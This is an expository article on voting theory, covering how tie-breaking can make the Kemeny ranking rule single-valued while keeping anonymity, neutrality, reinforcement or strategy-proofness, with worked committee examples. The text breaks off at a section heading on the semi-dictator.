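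3. Write out the number of supporters of every ranking in each renamed tally, in dictionary order. Compare the renamed tallies at the first place where they differ, and keep the one with the larger number.
4. Use the original ranking that became abc… in that tally to break the tie, as in the singleton method.

The table shows the comparison for the two voters with rankings abc and bca, and for the five voters. Each row gives the tally after the renaming that turns the ranking in the second column into abc.

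| Votes | Becomes abc | abc | acb | bac | bca | cab | cba |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| abc and bca | abc | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| abc and bca | bca | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Five voters | abc | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Five voters | bca | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In both examples, the rows first differ in the column for bca, where the row for abc has the larger number. The ranking abc therefore breaks the tie, and because it is one of the closest rankings, it is also the result. For the five voters, the singleton method gives the same result, though it uses cab to break the tie.

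Only the most popular rankings need checking, because the first number in the list is the support for abc…, and the method makes that number as large as possible. There are at most n such rankings, compared with m! possible renamings. Xia proves that the algorithm runs in polynomial time, but this covers only the tie-breaking, because the algorithm starts from a set of tied outcomes. For the Kemeny rule, that set is hard to find and can be very large.

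The method is neutral even though it uses alphabetical order. Renaming the alternatives on the ballots doesn't change which tallies step 3 can produce, so the same tally wins, and the original ranking behind it is renamed in the same way as the ballots. If a tally has no symmetry, any other order of the letters would also give the same result.

The order of comparison is arbitrary. The ballot bca moves the first alternative of abc to the bottom, while abc moves the last alternative of bca to the top. The method picks abc because bca comes before cab in the dictionary. A rule that compared those two columns in the opposite order would return bca and be just as anonymous and neutral. The ballots can therefore be used to choose between the two voters without using their names or the applicants' names, but there is no reason in the ballots for choosing one over the other, so someone whose ranking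 lost might reasonably prefer a coin toss.

### Ballots that leave alternatives out

The first step above depends on complete rankings. If each voter instead names two acceptable applicants, many different renamings turn one ballot into another, so the list of possible symmetries is no longer short.

*Computing Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia, 2024) handles such ballots by turning the tally into a graph, a set of points with lines between some of them. In the simplest case, every voter names two alternatives and no two ballots are the same. The alternatives are the points, and each ballot is a line between the two it names. A renaming of the alternatives that leaves the tally unchanged is then a symmetry of the graph.

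Canonical-labelling tie-breaking uses a canonical labelling, which renames the points of any graph so that two graphs with the same structure become identical. The labelling serves the same purpose as the winning tally in the earlier method. Tie-breaking starts by using the graph to group the alternatives that a symmetry can exchange. Feys also uses this grouping, called the orbit partition. The next step is to keep only the tied outcomes that every symmetry leaves unchanged. The method then applies the canonical labelling and chooses the remaining outcome that comes first under the new names.

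Suppose four committee members each nominate two candidates, and the ballots are ab, ad, bc and bd. Swapping a and d turns ab into bd and bd into ab, and leaves the other two ballots unchanged, so the tally stays the same. No relabelling that preserves the tally moves b or c. If the committee wants one winner and hasn't yet ruled anyone out, an anonymous and neutral rule can choose b or c. One canonical labelling in Xia's paper gives b, who also has the most nominations. If the committee wants to rank all four candidates, no such rule can choose a single ranking, because a and d are interchangeable in the ballots.

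Besides the outcome, the method returns a certificate of 1 or 0. A 1 means that the method kept both anonymity and neutrality at this profile, and a 0 means that no single-valued refinement of the same rule could have done so. For the four ballots above, the certificate is 1 when the committee elects b and 0 when it needs a full ranking.

A committee could publish this certificate with the result. When it is 0, the committee can also publish a renaming that leaves the tally unchanged, which anyone with the ballots can confirm in a few minutes. In the example, the applicants can see from the exchange of a and d why somebody had to draw lots between them. A certificate of 1 is less reassuring than it sounds, because the result abc would also get a 1 for the two voters who ranked abc and bca.

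For general ballots, Xia draws a point for each alternative and each kind of ballot. Lines show which alternatives a ballot contains and in what order, and a tail of extra points on each kind of ballot shows how many voters submitted it. With an algorithm by László Babai, this method runs in quasipolynomial time, which is slower than polynomial time but much faster than exponential time. A typical quasipolynomial growth rate is n^(log n).

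The extra time is needed because, as Xia proves, computing the certificate alone is as hard as graph isomorphism for many types of incomplete ballot. Graph isomorphism is the problem of deciding whether two graphs have the same structure, and no polynomial-time method for it was known in 2024. When the committee wants a full ranking, the question can often be stated more simply as whether the graph has any symmetry. Polynomial time is enough if the number of alternatives is bounded, or if every ballot ranks all but a bounded number of them.

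### How often does symmetry still prevent a choice?

A most equitable refinement keeps both properties whenever possible, so no other refinement fails less often, however people vote. For complete rankings, it fails exactly when the tally is symmetric.

Suppose there are three alternatives and each voter independently picks one of the six rankings at random. The chance of a symmetric tally is then as follows.

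| Voters | Chance of a symmetric tally |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 5.6% |
| 4 | 20.8% |
| 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 5.8% |
| 20 | 2.1% |
| 100 | 0.2% |

The ties between five voters are never forced, although 6.9% of their profiles produce one.

For even numbers of voters, the rate of decline depends on how many pairs of rankings must have equal support. With three alternatives, exchanging a and b pairs abc with bac, acb with bca, and cab with cba. The tally stays the same only if both rankings in each pair have equal support. In a large electorate of n voters, each of these equalities has a probability of order n^(-1/2), so all three together have a probability of order n^(-3/2). With m alternatives there are m!/2 pairs, so the probability is of order n^(-m!/4).

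*The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* contains general results of this kind for rules that elect one winner. They rest on smoothed analysis, which Spielman and Teng introduced to study the practical performance of algorithms whose worst cases are very slow. An adversary who wants to make failure as likely as possible gives each voter a probability distribution over rankings, and may coordinate these choices across voters. The voters then draw their ballots independently. The adversary must choose from a closed set of distributions, all of which give every ranking at least some fixed positive probability. The results below also require that some mixture of these distributions makes all rankings equally likely. The number of alternatives stays fixed while the number of voters grows.

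Under these assumptions, the singleton method fails with a probability of order at most n^(-m!/4), whichever anonymous and neutral rule produced the tied winners. When m is even, no rule that elects one winner can guarantee a faster decline for all n. When m is odd, a better rate is possible because exchanging alternatives in pairs leaves at least one in place, and a rule can elect that one. With three alternatives, the best rate is n^(-2), compared with n^(-3/2) for the singleton method. This doesn't help someone who wants a full ranking, because exchanging even two alternatives changes every strict ranking.

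Xia's comparison with older tie-breakers covers positional scoring rules, such as the Borda rule, which give points for each place on a ballot, but it doesn't cover the Kemeny rule. If a positional scoring rule breaks ties with a fixed list or a chosen voter, then for infinitely many numbers of voters n, the adversary can make the probability of failure at least some constant times n^(-1/2). This is because a tie between two leading candidates requires only that their total scores be equal. With four alternatives, the rate is n^(-1/2) for the older tie-breakers and n^(-6) for the newer one.

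Xia later found that, with most-favorable-permutation tie-breaking, the chance of failure depends on the smallest divisor q of n from 2 to m. It is of order at most n^(-(1 − 1/q)·m!/2), and it is zero if n has no such divisor. Many common rules reach this rate because they elect only from a group of alternatives that almost every voter puts at the top. A rule that lets any alternative win can sometimes do better, but only by electing alternatives like d in the earlier example, which everyone ranked last.

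These rates describe large electorates with few alternatives. With ten alternatives, the exponent m!/4 is 907,200, so the formula is of no use to a committee of twelve. The rates also assume that voters choose their rankings independently. If two parties of equal size always submit opposite rankings, every election is a symmetric tie, however many members they have. But if all voters lean towards the same ranking, so that no mixture of their distributions is symmetric, the chance of failure falls exponentially as the number of voters grows.

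### What happens when two groups merge

Breaking ties with a fixed list preserves reinforcement, which means that if two groups separately adopt the same ranking, they also adopt it when their votes are pooled. The singleton method does not preserve reinforcement. Let P be the five voters, and let Q be a separate group of 13. Their tallies are as follows.

| Ranking | P | Q | P and Q together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
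| abc | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| acb | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bac | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| bca | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| cab | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| cba | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In Q, a beats b by 7–6, c beats a by 7–6, and b beats c by 9–4. The closest rankings are abc and bca, each at a total distance of 17, so both groups have the same two closest rankings. Both groups also have cab as their most popular singleton, and both adopt abc.

Because the Kemeny rule satisfies reinforcement, the combined group also has abc and bca as its closest rankings. But cab now has five supporters, the same number as abc and bca. The only singleton is bac, with three supporters, and it puts b first, so the combined group adopts bca. Two departments that had each offered the job to a would offer it to b after merging, even though no one's ranking had changed.

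Most-favorable-permutation tie-breaking has the same problem and gives the same results for these groups. In Q, only cab has the largest support, so it breaks the tie in favour of abc. In the combined group, three rankings share the largest support, and bca gives the winning tally.

This drawback comes from letting a ranking outside the tied set decide the tie, since adding voters can change which ranking that is, and not from anonymity and neutrality themselves. A group can instead compare the tied rankings directly. It first keeps the ones that the most voters submitted. Among those, it keeps the ones for which the most voters submitted the same ranking with the last two places exchanged, then with the first two exchanged, and so on through all m! rearrangements of the places in some fixed order.

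If two of the rankings closest to the votes tie at every step, renaming the alternatives to turn one ranking into the other leaves the tally unchanged. So this method breaks every tie that symmetry doesn't force. With a fixed list to break the remaining ties in symmetric tallies, it is a most equitable refinement.

It also satisfies reinforcement. Suppose P and Q both adopt R, and let R′ be another closest ranking for the combined group. Then R′ is also a closest ranking for P and for Q. At the first step where R and R′ differ in either group, R is ahead in one group and ahead or level in the other. The combined group's numbers are the sums of the two groups' numbers, so R is ahead there too. If R and R′ never differ, the fixed list puts R ahead of R′ for P, Q and the combined group.

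Under this method, the two groups above choose different rankings, so there is no common choice for the merged group to overturn. In P, abc and bca have equal support. The first difference between them is that two voters submitted bca, a rotation of abc, while only one submitted cab, the same rotation of bca, so P adopts abc. In Q, nobody submitted acb, which swaps the last two places of abc, but three voters submitted bac, which does the same to bca, so Q adopts bca. The combined group also adopts bca.

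### The tie-breakers of chess tournaments

Chess organisers have long used a sequence of comparisons of this kind. In a Swiss-system tournament, where players meet opponents with similar scores and most pairs never meet, several players often finish level. In the typical sequence Feys describes, organisers first compare Buchholz scores, which add up the final scores of a player's opponents. They may then use the Sonneborn–Berger score, which adds the scores of the opponents a player beat and half the scores of those the player drew with. Next, they look at the result of any game between the tied players. If the players are still tied, organisers toss a coin or use alphabetical order.

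Like a most equitable refinement, this sequence uses the record first and something arbitrary only as a last resort. Feys describes such systems as "honest until forced to be arbitrary". This description is slightly too generous, because a short list of criteria can run out while the record still contains unused differences.

Suppose 32 players enter a tournament, and after four rounds two of them have won every game without meeting each other. One player's opponents finished with 3, 3, 2 and 1 points, and the other's with 3, 2, 2 and 2. Both players have Buchholz and Sonneborn–Berger scores of 9, so the organisers toss a coin. But no renaming that preserves the record could exchange the two players, because their opponents' scores differ, and a most equitable method would have to use that difference.

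Still, I wouldn't say the coin toss is a mistake, and few organisers would.

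## Can anonymity or neutrality be weakened instead of given up?

When the tally is symmetric, tournament organisers can toss a coin. A group that wants the same ballots always to produce the same ranking has to treat at least one voter or alternative differently from the others, but it can keep part of the symmetry. If a chair breaks the ties, for example, the other members can still swap ballots without changing the result. Some groups treat voters or candidates differently on purpose. Bubboloni and Gori mention faculty committees in which full professors have more say than associate professors, and hiring procedures that give female candidates an advantage.

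### Symmetry within groups

Bubboloni and Gori divide the voters into subcommittees and the alternatives into classes. Voters in the same subcommittee must be able to exchange ballots without changing the outcome, and renaming alternatives within a class must rename the outcome in the same way. The rule may treat voters in different subcommittees differently, and likewise alternatives in different classes.

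Let the subcommittees have sizes n₁, …, nᵣ and the classes sizes m₁, …, mₛ. A single-valued ranking rule with this symmetry exists if and only if

gcd(n₁, …, nᵣ, m₁! × … × mₛ!) = 1.

This means that any prime that divides the size of every subcommittee is larger than the size of every class. With one subcommittee and one class, this is the earlier condition gcd(n, m!) = 1.

The earlier proof still works if we apply it to every subcommittee at once. If such a prime p exists, each subcommittee can split evenly among p rankings that rotate p alternatives from one class. The same renaming then preserves every subcommittee's tally.

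Conversely, if no such prime exists, every permitted renaming that moves an alternative changes at least one subcommittee's tally, so the family construction gives a rule.

A single chair and a complete fixed agenda are the two extremes. The chair is a subcommittee of size 1, so the gcd is 1 whatever the other numbers are. A complete agenda puts every alternative in its own class, so the product of factorials is 1. The condition concerns only who must be treated alike, not who should benefit. Bubboloni and Gori point out that a rule for choosing one winner could break ties in favour of the alternative the president likes least and still have the same symmetry as the usual method.

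### Nine voters, three voters

With nine voters and three alternatives, a rule that always returns one ranking can't be both anonymous and neutral, because three voters may submit abc, three bca and three cab. Rotating the names of the alternatives leaves this tally unchanged but changes any ranking the rule could return. Suppose instead that the committee is split into a group of four and a group of five, and the rule must treat voters alike only within each group. A rotation could preserve both groups' tallies only if both group sizes were divisible by three, and swapping two names could do so only if both were even. Four and five meet neither condition, so no renaming preserves the votes. A neutral rule that returns one ranking therefore exists, and it doesn't give any single voter a special role.

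One such rule lets the group of five break ties, as a chair would. Fully anonymous and neutral rules exist for five voters and three alternatives, such as the elimination procedure of Athanasoglou and colleagues. The committee applies this procedure to the five ballots, then uses the resulting ranking to choose among the rankings closest to all nine votes. Suppose three of the five voted abc, one bca and one cab. The procedure gives abc, which is one of the three closest rankings, so the committee adopts it.

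Now suppose a voter in the group of five who submitted abc swaps ballots with a voter in the group of four who submitted bca. The nine ballots are the same overall, but the group of five now has two for abc, two for bca and one for cab. The procedure and the committee both give bca.

Groups whose sizes have no common factor above 1 work for any number of alternatives. Bubboloni and Gori list the options for two groups: a committee of seven can split 1–6, 2–5 or 3–4, and a committee of eight can split 1–7 or 3–5. With three or more alternatives, a committee of two, three, four or six that uses subcommittees must put at least one person in a group of their own. Six people, for example, can form groups of at least two only as 6, 4–2, 3–3 or 2–2–2, and the sizes have such a factor each time.

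Treating the groups equally adds a requirement. With two alternatives, six voters can be divided into two groups of three if one group has priority. If the groups must be interchangeable, the rule fails when one group unanimously submits ab and the other ba. Bubboloni and Gori's condition for this case replaces each group's size with the total number of voters in all groups of that size, which is 6 here.

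Three voters can keep full anonymity over three alternatives if they mark one alternative as the status quo. This divides the alternatives into classes of sizes 1 and 2, and gcd(3, 1! × 2!) = 1. If a is the status quo, the committee can choose, among the rankings closest to the votes, the one that places a highest. For the Condorcet cycle abc, bca, cab, it adopts abc. If b and c exchange names, the ballots become acb, cba and bac, and it adopts acb, as neutrality between b and c requires. Breaking ties alphabetically would also have fixed an order between b and c. With three voters, only these two tallies produce a tie, so the special treatment of a affects 12 of the 216 profiles.

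Other weakenings don't help. Bubboloni and Nardi consider a rule for three voters and three alternatives that has to respect only rotations. If the voters sit round a table and each passes their ballot to the left, the outcome must stay the same, and rotating the alternatives' names must rotate the outcome. A rule can easily meet either demand alone, but not both, because in the Condorcet cycle passing the ballots round has the same effect as rotating the names.

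### Kemeny, Borda and Copeland

Any set-valued ranking rule with the required symmetry within groups has a single-valued version with that symmetry exactly when the gcd is 1. This covers the Kemeny and Borda rules, and the Copeland rule, which ranks alternatives by how they do in majority contests against the others. Bubboloni and Gori (2018) obtained the corresponding result for efficient rules that choose one winner in *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences*.

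A committee may also require reversal symmetry, which involves no renaming. It means that if every voter reverses their ballot, the outcome reverses too. This requires at least one subcommittee to have an odd number of members. If all were even, half of each could submit abc and half cba. Reversing the ballots would leave every tally unchanged, so the outcome would have to be its own reverse, which is impossible. Fully anonymous voters form a single subcommittee, so if their number is even, a fixed agenda can't give them a reversal-symmetric rule.

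When the sizes meet both requirements, Bubboloni and Gori show that the Borda and Copeland rules have suitable single-valued versions. Other rules must meet an additional technical condition, and the Kemeny rule can fail it. The five voters with two ballots for abc, two for bca and one for cab are an example. Reverse all five ballots and then exchange the names b and c:

abc → cba → bca, bca → acb → abc, cab → bac → cab.

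The tally is the same as before, so an anonymous, neutral and reversal-symmetric rule must return a ranking that these two steps leave unchanged. The only such rankings are bac and cab. Neither is a closest ranking, since the only closest rankings are abc and bca, which the steps swap. Making the voter with cab the chair doesn't help, because the steps also leave that ballot unchanged. The Borda rule returns bac.

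A committee of five can't add reversal symmetry to an anonymous, neutral rule that picks one of the rankings closest to the votes. It can add the weaker requirement that reversing every vote always changes the resulting ranking. Bubboloni and Gori prove that the Kemeny rule has a single-valued version with this property whenever the numbers of voters and alternatives permit one.

### Equally many victories

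*Anonymous, neutral, and resolute social choice revisited* (Ozkes and Sanver, 2020) weakens neutrality differently. Its condition, consequential neutrality, applies to rules that elect one winner and requires every alternative to win in the same number of profiles. Every neutral single-winner rule satisfies it.

With two voters and two alternatives, there are four profiles. If the rule respects unanimity, a wins when both voters submit ab and b wins when both submit ba. Anonymity requires the same winner at the other two profiles, where the voters disagree. One alternative therefore wins three times and the other once, so consequential neutrality fails.

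Without unanimity, the condition can be met in strange ways. Exactly six single-valued rules let a and b win twice each. Two of them always follow one particular voter, and two always do the opposite of what one particular voter wants. The remaining two are anonymous. One elects a when the voters agree and b when they disagree, so a wins even if both voters prefer b. The other exchanges a and b. (The counting formula in the 2020 working paper gives 12 rules for this case, because it counts each of them twice.)

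The condition is more useful with more alternatives. With six voters and five alternatives, no anonymous and neutral rule always elects one winner, because 5 = 2 + 3 and both 2 and 3 divide 6. Ozkes and Sanver first narrow the alternatives by keeping those with the most first places, recounting among them, and repeating until all that remain have the same number of first places. The number of remaining alternatives must divide 6, so it is 1, 2 or 3.

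The group can settle two-way ties by arranging a, b, c, d and e in a circle and letting each alternative win against the next two. For example, a wins ties with b and c but loses ties with d and e. Each alternative wins two of its four possible two-way ties, and every pair ties at equally many profiles because the narrowing is neutral. A similar assignment gives each alternative two of the ten possible three-way ties. The resulting rule is anonymous and efficient, and all five alternatives win equally often.

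The same method works whenever the number of alternatives is prime and doesn't divide the number of voters. Ozkes and Sanver also prove that an anonymous rule with consequential neutrality exists whenever there are more alternatives than voters, though it may not be efficient. They find no numbers of voters and alternatives for which such a rule is impossible, and leave open whether any exist.

For the Kemeny rule, the condition already fails with three voters and three alternatives. Of the 216 profiles, 204 have a unique closest ranking, and by neutrality each alternative comes first in 68 of them. The other 12 are the six orderings of the Condorcet cycle and the six orderings of its reverse. An anonymous tie-breaking rule must give the same result for all six orderings of the same votes, so each alternative comes first in 0, 6 or 12 of these profiles, never in the 4 needed for all three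 to come first equally often.

I doubt that the equal count does much to make up for losing a particular tie. In the circle, b loses every two-way tie with a and is compensated only through ties with c and d, in elections that may never happen. The count also weights every profile equally, however unlikely it is.

### Equal roles

*Equitable Voting Rules* (Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues, 2018) weakens anonymity in elections with two alternatives, without dividing the voters into ranks. A rule is equitable if, for any two voters v and w, some rearrangement of all the voters puts v in w's place and leaves the outcome unchanged however people vote. Anonymity requires every rearrangement to leave the outcome unchanged.

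Their main example has nine voters in three counties of three. Each county chooses by majority, and the majority of counties decides. The rule is equitable because any voter can take any other's place without changing the outcome, as long as the members of each county stay together. But it isn't anonymous. Suppose voters 1 to 5 support A and voters 6 to 9 support B. A carries the first two counties and wins. If voters 5 and 9 exchange ballots, B carries the last two counties and wins, although A still has five votes to four. A dictatorship isn't equitable, because no rearrangement that preserves the outcomes can move the dictator.

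The condition allows much smaller groups to control the outcome than majority rule does. Suppose 100 professors each belong to one of ten departments and one of ten university committees, with exactly one professor for each combination. If every member of some department and some committee votes the same way, their choice wins. Otherwise, the majority decides. A department and a committee together have 19 members, who can outvote the other 81.

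Bartholdi and colleagues prove that under an equitable rule, a group that can force the outcome (a winning group) must have at least √n members, here ten. The proof is simplest when the voters sit in a circle and rotating them never changes an outcome. Rotating a winning group S then also gives a winning group. Any two winning groups must share a member, since otherwise they could force different outcomes at the same time. So each of the n rotations moves some member of S to a place held by a member of S. There are |S|² ordered pairs of members, and each pair corresponds to only one rotation, so |S|² is at least n.

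A stronger condition requires that any ordered list of k voters can take the place of any other such list. With k = 6, majority rule is the only rule that satisfies this condition, treats the alternatives alike and always responds to added support, whatever the number of voters. For most numbers of voters, the same result holds with k = 2.

### Even numbers of voters

Some equitable rules avoid ties when the number of voters is even, which no anonymous and neutral rule can do. *Existence of Fair Resolute Voting Rules* (Dhar, Mittal and Thomas, 2026) gives an example with six voters. A majority of four or more wins, so the rule only has to settle the 3–3 splits.

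One rule for breaking 3–3 ties among six voters can be described by seating voters 1 to 5 in order round a table, with voter 6 apart. A trio that includes voter 6 wins if its other two members are neighbours. A trio without voter 6 wins unless its members sit in three consecutive seats. Exactly one trio wins in any 3–3 split. Voter 6 has no special role, because exchanging 6 with 5 and, at the same time, 1 with 4 turns every winning trio into a winning trio. Rotating the table does too, and combining these changes can move any voter to any place. Each voter is on the winning side in five of the ten possible splits, whereas a chair with a casting vote would be on the winning side in all ten.

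Other even numbers of voters are harder. Suppose a rearrangement that never changes the outcome moves all voters round circles of even size. If the voters on each circle alternate between ab and ba, moving everyone one step has the same effect as exchanging a and b. The outcome must then stay the same, but neutrality requires it to change, which is a contradiction. *Permutation groups, derangements and connections* (2026) shows that an equitable rule without ties exists if and only if some group of rearrangements can take any voter to any place but contains no rearrangement that moves every voter and whose order is a power of 2. The order of a rearrangement is the smallest number of repetitions that brings everyone back to where they started.

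No such group exists when n is itself a power of 2, such as 2, 4 or 8. There is no complete answer for the other even numbers. John Isbell conjectured in 1960 that for any odd number b, no equitable rule exists for 2^k · b voters once k is large enough. The November 2026 survey still lists this as a conjecture.

Dhar and colleagues require only that voters have equal influence, and determine exactly which numbers of voters allow it. A voter's Banzhaf index is the probability that their vote decides the outcome when everyone else votes by tossing a coin. A rule without ties can give all voters the same Banzhaf index for every number of voters except 2, 4 and 8. A voter's Shapley–Shubik index is the probability that they turn a losing group into a winning one when voters join the group in random order. A rule without ties cannot give all voters the same Shapley–Shubik index exactly when the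 number of voters is 2, 4, 8 or a higher power of 2.

Equal roles help much less with longer rankings. *Smallest cyclically covering subspaces of F_q^n, and lower bounds in Isbell's conjecture* (2018) cites a theorem by Fein, Kantor and Schacher about groups of rearrangements that can move any voter to any place. Every such group contains a rearrangement that moves every voter and whose order is a power of some prime p. The voters move in cycles whose lengths are all multiples of p, so p divides n.

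The argument with alternating ballots also works if there are at least p alternatives. Rotating p alternatives at the top of the ballot gives p rankings, which are assigned in order to the voters round each circle. Moving every voter one step then has the same effect as renaming the alternatives, so no neutral rule with these symmetries can return a single ranking.

Equal roles, neutrality and a single ranking are therefore incompatible whenever m is at least the largest prime factor of n. If full anonymity is required instead of equal roles, they are incompatible whenever m is at least the smallest prime factor of n. For nine voters, the smallest and largest prime factors are both 3, so weakening anonymity to equal roles gains nothing, and the split into four and five works only because the two groups have different roles. Six voters can have equal roles with two alternatives, but not with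 three.

### Is this still what anonymity was for?

Anonymity was meant to give every member's ballot the same weight and to make unsigned ballots possible.

Bartholdi and colleagues have a reasonable case that equitable rules treat voters equally. Under such a rule, no voter has reason to prefer another voter's place to their own before anyone knows how people will vote. Several countries elect governments through districts on roughly this principle, and few people would call their voters unequal in the way a dictator and a subject are. Anonymity also requires that swapping ballots between voters never change the result, which is more than equal treatment seems to need.

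But voters usually care about the election they are in. In the county example, B's supporters can win with four of the nine votes because of where they live. Someone who knows how people tend to vote can draw the boundaries to produce that result, and the rule will still be equitable. Bartholdi and colleagues acknowledge that such rules are open to gerrymandering, but treat gerrymandering as a separate problem.

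Subcommittees are easiest to defend when the distinction between members already exists. If a faculty has decided that full professors should have more say, a rule that lets them break ties follows from that decision. Bubboloni and Gori write that the choice of symmetries must reflect the kind of committee and the purpose of the decision, but they also suggest that a planner can pick two numbers without a common factor and split the committee into groups of those sizes. A member of the group of four could then fairly ask why the other five break the ties, and the only reason is that some group had to. The committee could choose the groups by lot, but it would do just as well to choose among the tied rankings by lot.

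With subcommittees, ballots can be unsigned if each group has its own box. In the earlier example, the count requires only the tally of the group of five and the tally of all nine. A chair's ballot can't be kept secret this way, and neither can any ballot under the six-voter rule, because settling a 3–3 split requires knowing which three people voted together.

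## Does the way of choosing one ranking affect whether voters answer truthfully?

The rules so far treat each ballot as the voter's true ranking. But voters who know the rule may get a result they prefer by submitting a different one, and the ranking closest to the ballots may then be far from the voters' real opinions. Whether lying helps a voter depends partly on how the rule breaks ties.

A rule is Kemeny strategy-proof, or strategy-proof for short, if no voter can reduce the Kemeny distance between the result and their true ranking by submitting a different ranking while the other ballots stay the same.

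### Is distance what voters care about?

The definition assumes that a voter with the ranking abc is indifferent between bac and acb, since each is one swap away. Nishimura and Ok (2022), in *A class of dissimilarity semimetrics for preference relations*, object that the two swaps matter differently to someone who will use the ranking to make choices. Athanasoglou and colleagues adapt their example to a department that will hire the highest-ranked applicant still available. If all three applicants are available, or only a and b, the department hires a under acb and b under bac, so the voter prefers acb. If only b and c are available, it hires c under acb and b under bac, so the voter prefers bac. If only a and c are available, it hires a under both rankings. So acb is better for the voter in two cases and worse in one.

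The difference grows with longer lists. With five alternatives, swapping the top two changes which alternative is chosen from eight of the possible sets of available alternatives, while swapping the bottom two changes the choice only from the set containing just those two. Nishimura and Ok propose a distance that counts these changes, so the first swap is eight times as large as the second.

Athanasoglou and colleagues accept the criticism but keep the Kemeny distance, because some restriction on voters' preferences seems necessary. They cite a 2018 result by Bonkoungou, one of the three authors, that only dictatorship is both strategy-proof and neutral if voters may differ in how they compare rankings other than their own.

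### Two alternatives

With two alternatives, a voter gets either their own ranking or its reverse, so the choice of distance doesn't matter. For an odd number of voters, majority rule is the only anonymous, neutral and strategy-proof rule. This is a version of a theorem Kenneth May proved in 1952.

An anonymous rule depends only on k, the number of voters who submit ab. Suppose the rule returned ab for some k but ba for k + 1. One of the k + 1 supporters of ab could then get ab by submitting ba. A strategy-proof rule must therefore return ab when k reaches some quota and ba otherwise. Neutrality requires the rule to return ab for exactly one of k and n − k, which fixes the quota at (n + 1)/2.

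Without neutrality, any quota is possible. A committee could require two thirds for ab, or return ab in a tie and thereby favour a as the status quo. (The quota has to range from 0 to n + 1 to include both constant rules. Athanasoglou and colleagues stop at n, which leaves out the rule that always returns ba.)

Without anonymity, the rule can instead specify which groups win. A winning group must still win when members are added, and for any group, either it or the group of everyone else must win, but not both. Moulin showed that these "collegial" rules are the only neutral, strategy-proof ones. They include majority rule with a chair's casting vote, the election by counties, and the six-voter rule that settles 3–3 splits by seating. So with two alternatives, voters have no reason to lie under either the fixed list or the chair's casting vote.

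### Three alternatives

With three alternatives, the Kemeny rule can be strategy-proof, but not with every fixed list. Put the six rankings in a circle so that neighbours differ by one swap:

abc, acb, cab, cba, bca, bac.

The first ranking on the list and its reverse divide the circle into two halves, with two other rankings in each. Athanasoglou and colleagues prove that the rule is strategy-proof if and only if the list places at least one ranking from each half ahead of that reverse. Every dictionary list meets this condition because the reverse of its first ranking comes last.

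A tie-breaking list that starts with cab and then bac can reward a voter for lying. If two voters truthfully submit abc and cba, all six rankings are equally close, so the rule returns cab, at distance 2 from the first voter's true ranking. If the first voter submits bac instead, the ballots agree only that b is above a. The closest rankings are now bac, bca and cba, and the rule returns bac, at distance 1 from abc. The proof also shows that this kind of lie requires an even number of voters, so with an odd number any fixed list prevents it.

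A chair who breaks ties by dictionary order doesn't give voters a reason to answer untruthfully either. The other voters can't change the dictionary list. The list runs from the ranking nearest the chair's own to the farthest, so if the chair holds abc, the distances are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. An honest chair therefore gets the nearest of the tied rankings. By the theorem, submitting a different ballot wouldn't help the chair even if the honest list stayed in place. Changing the list as well can't produce a nearer ranking from the same tied set.

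Using the votes themselves to break ties is riskier. For five voters and three alternatives, the Kemeny rule has six versions that are anonymous, neutral and single-valued. They differ only in the rankings they return for two tallies and for the tallies obtained from those two by renaming the alternatives. In the first tally, two voters submit abc, two submit bca and one submits cab. In the second, two voters submit abc, and the other three submit bca, cab and cba, one each.

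| Result for the first tally | Result for the second tally | A lie that pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| abc | abc | In the second tally, the voter with cba submits cab and gets cab |
| abc | bca | In the first tally, a voter with bca submits cba and gets bca |
| abc | cab | None |
| bca | abc | In the second tally, the voter with cba submits bca and gets bca |
| bca | bca | None |
| bca | cab | In the first tally, a voter with abc submits acb and gets abc |

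Checking every change of a single ballot shows that exactly two of the six rules are strategy-proof. A committee of five with three applicants can therefore have an anonymous, neutral, strategy-proof rule that always returns one closest ranking, but only if it uses one of those two. Both of Xia's methods, the singleton method and most-favorable-permutation tie-breaking, give the rule in the first row, which is not strategy-proof. Under that rule, the voter whose true ranking is cba gets abc by voting honestly, and abc disagrees with cba on every pair. If the voter submits cab instead, the tally becomes the original with the applicants renamed, and the resulting ranking disagrees with cba on only one pair.

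### Rules that always return somebody's ballot

With three voters and three alternatives, voters never split evenly on a pair, and the Kemeny rule has a tie only when the ballots form a Condorcet cycle or its reverse. In every other case, one ballot lies between the other two. This median ballot agrees with a majority on every pair, so it is the only ranking closest to the votes.

Athanasoglou and colleagues identify every strategy-proof rule for this case that always returns one of the ballots and is either anonymous or neutral. Apart from dictatorships, all of these rules return the median ballot when there is one. An anonymous rule chooses one of the three ballots in the cycle and one of the three in its reverse, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 rules. Alphabetical tie-breaking, for example, chooses abc and acb. A neutral rule returns one fixed voter's ballot in half of the twelve cyclic profiles,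 and the same or another fixed voter's ballot in the other half. If it is the same voter in both halves, that voter acts as a chair who breaks all ties.

This doesn't extend to an even number of voters. With at least three alternatives, no anonymous, strategy-proof rule then always returns somebody's ballot. For two voters, the proof goes round the circle of rankings. Suppose the rule returns the second voter's ballot for abc and cba. Let the voters take turns moving one step:

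| First ballot | Second ballot |
| --- | --- |
| abc | cba |
| abc | bca |
| acb | bca |
| acb | bac |
| cab | bac |
| cab | abc |
| cba | abc |

The second voter's ballot must win every time. When the second voter moves, their new ranking is one swap from their old ballot and two swaps from the first voter's ballot. If voting truthfully made the first voter's ballot win, the second voter would do better by submitting their old ballot, which would still win. When the first voter moves, their new ballot is one swap from their old ranking, while the second voter's ballot is two swaps from it. If the new ballot won, a first voter who still held the old ranking would do better by submitting the new ballot, so the new ballot can't win.

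At the end the two voters have exchanged ballots, but the result has changed from cba to abc, which violates anonymity. If the rule initially returns the first voter's ballot, the same argument works with the voters' roles reversed.

Athanasoglou and colleagues prove a similar impossibility result for at least four alternatives when the number of voters is a multiple of three. Lederer, in a later version of *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, calls the requirement demanding and notes that every commonly considered rule violates it. The Kemeny rule, for example, sometimes returns a compromise ranking that nobody submitted.

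### Keeping neutrality: the semi-dictator

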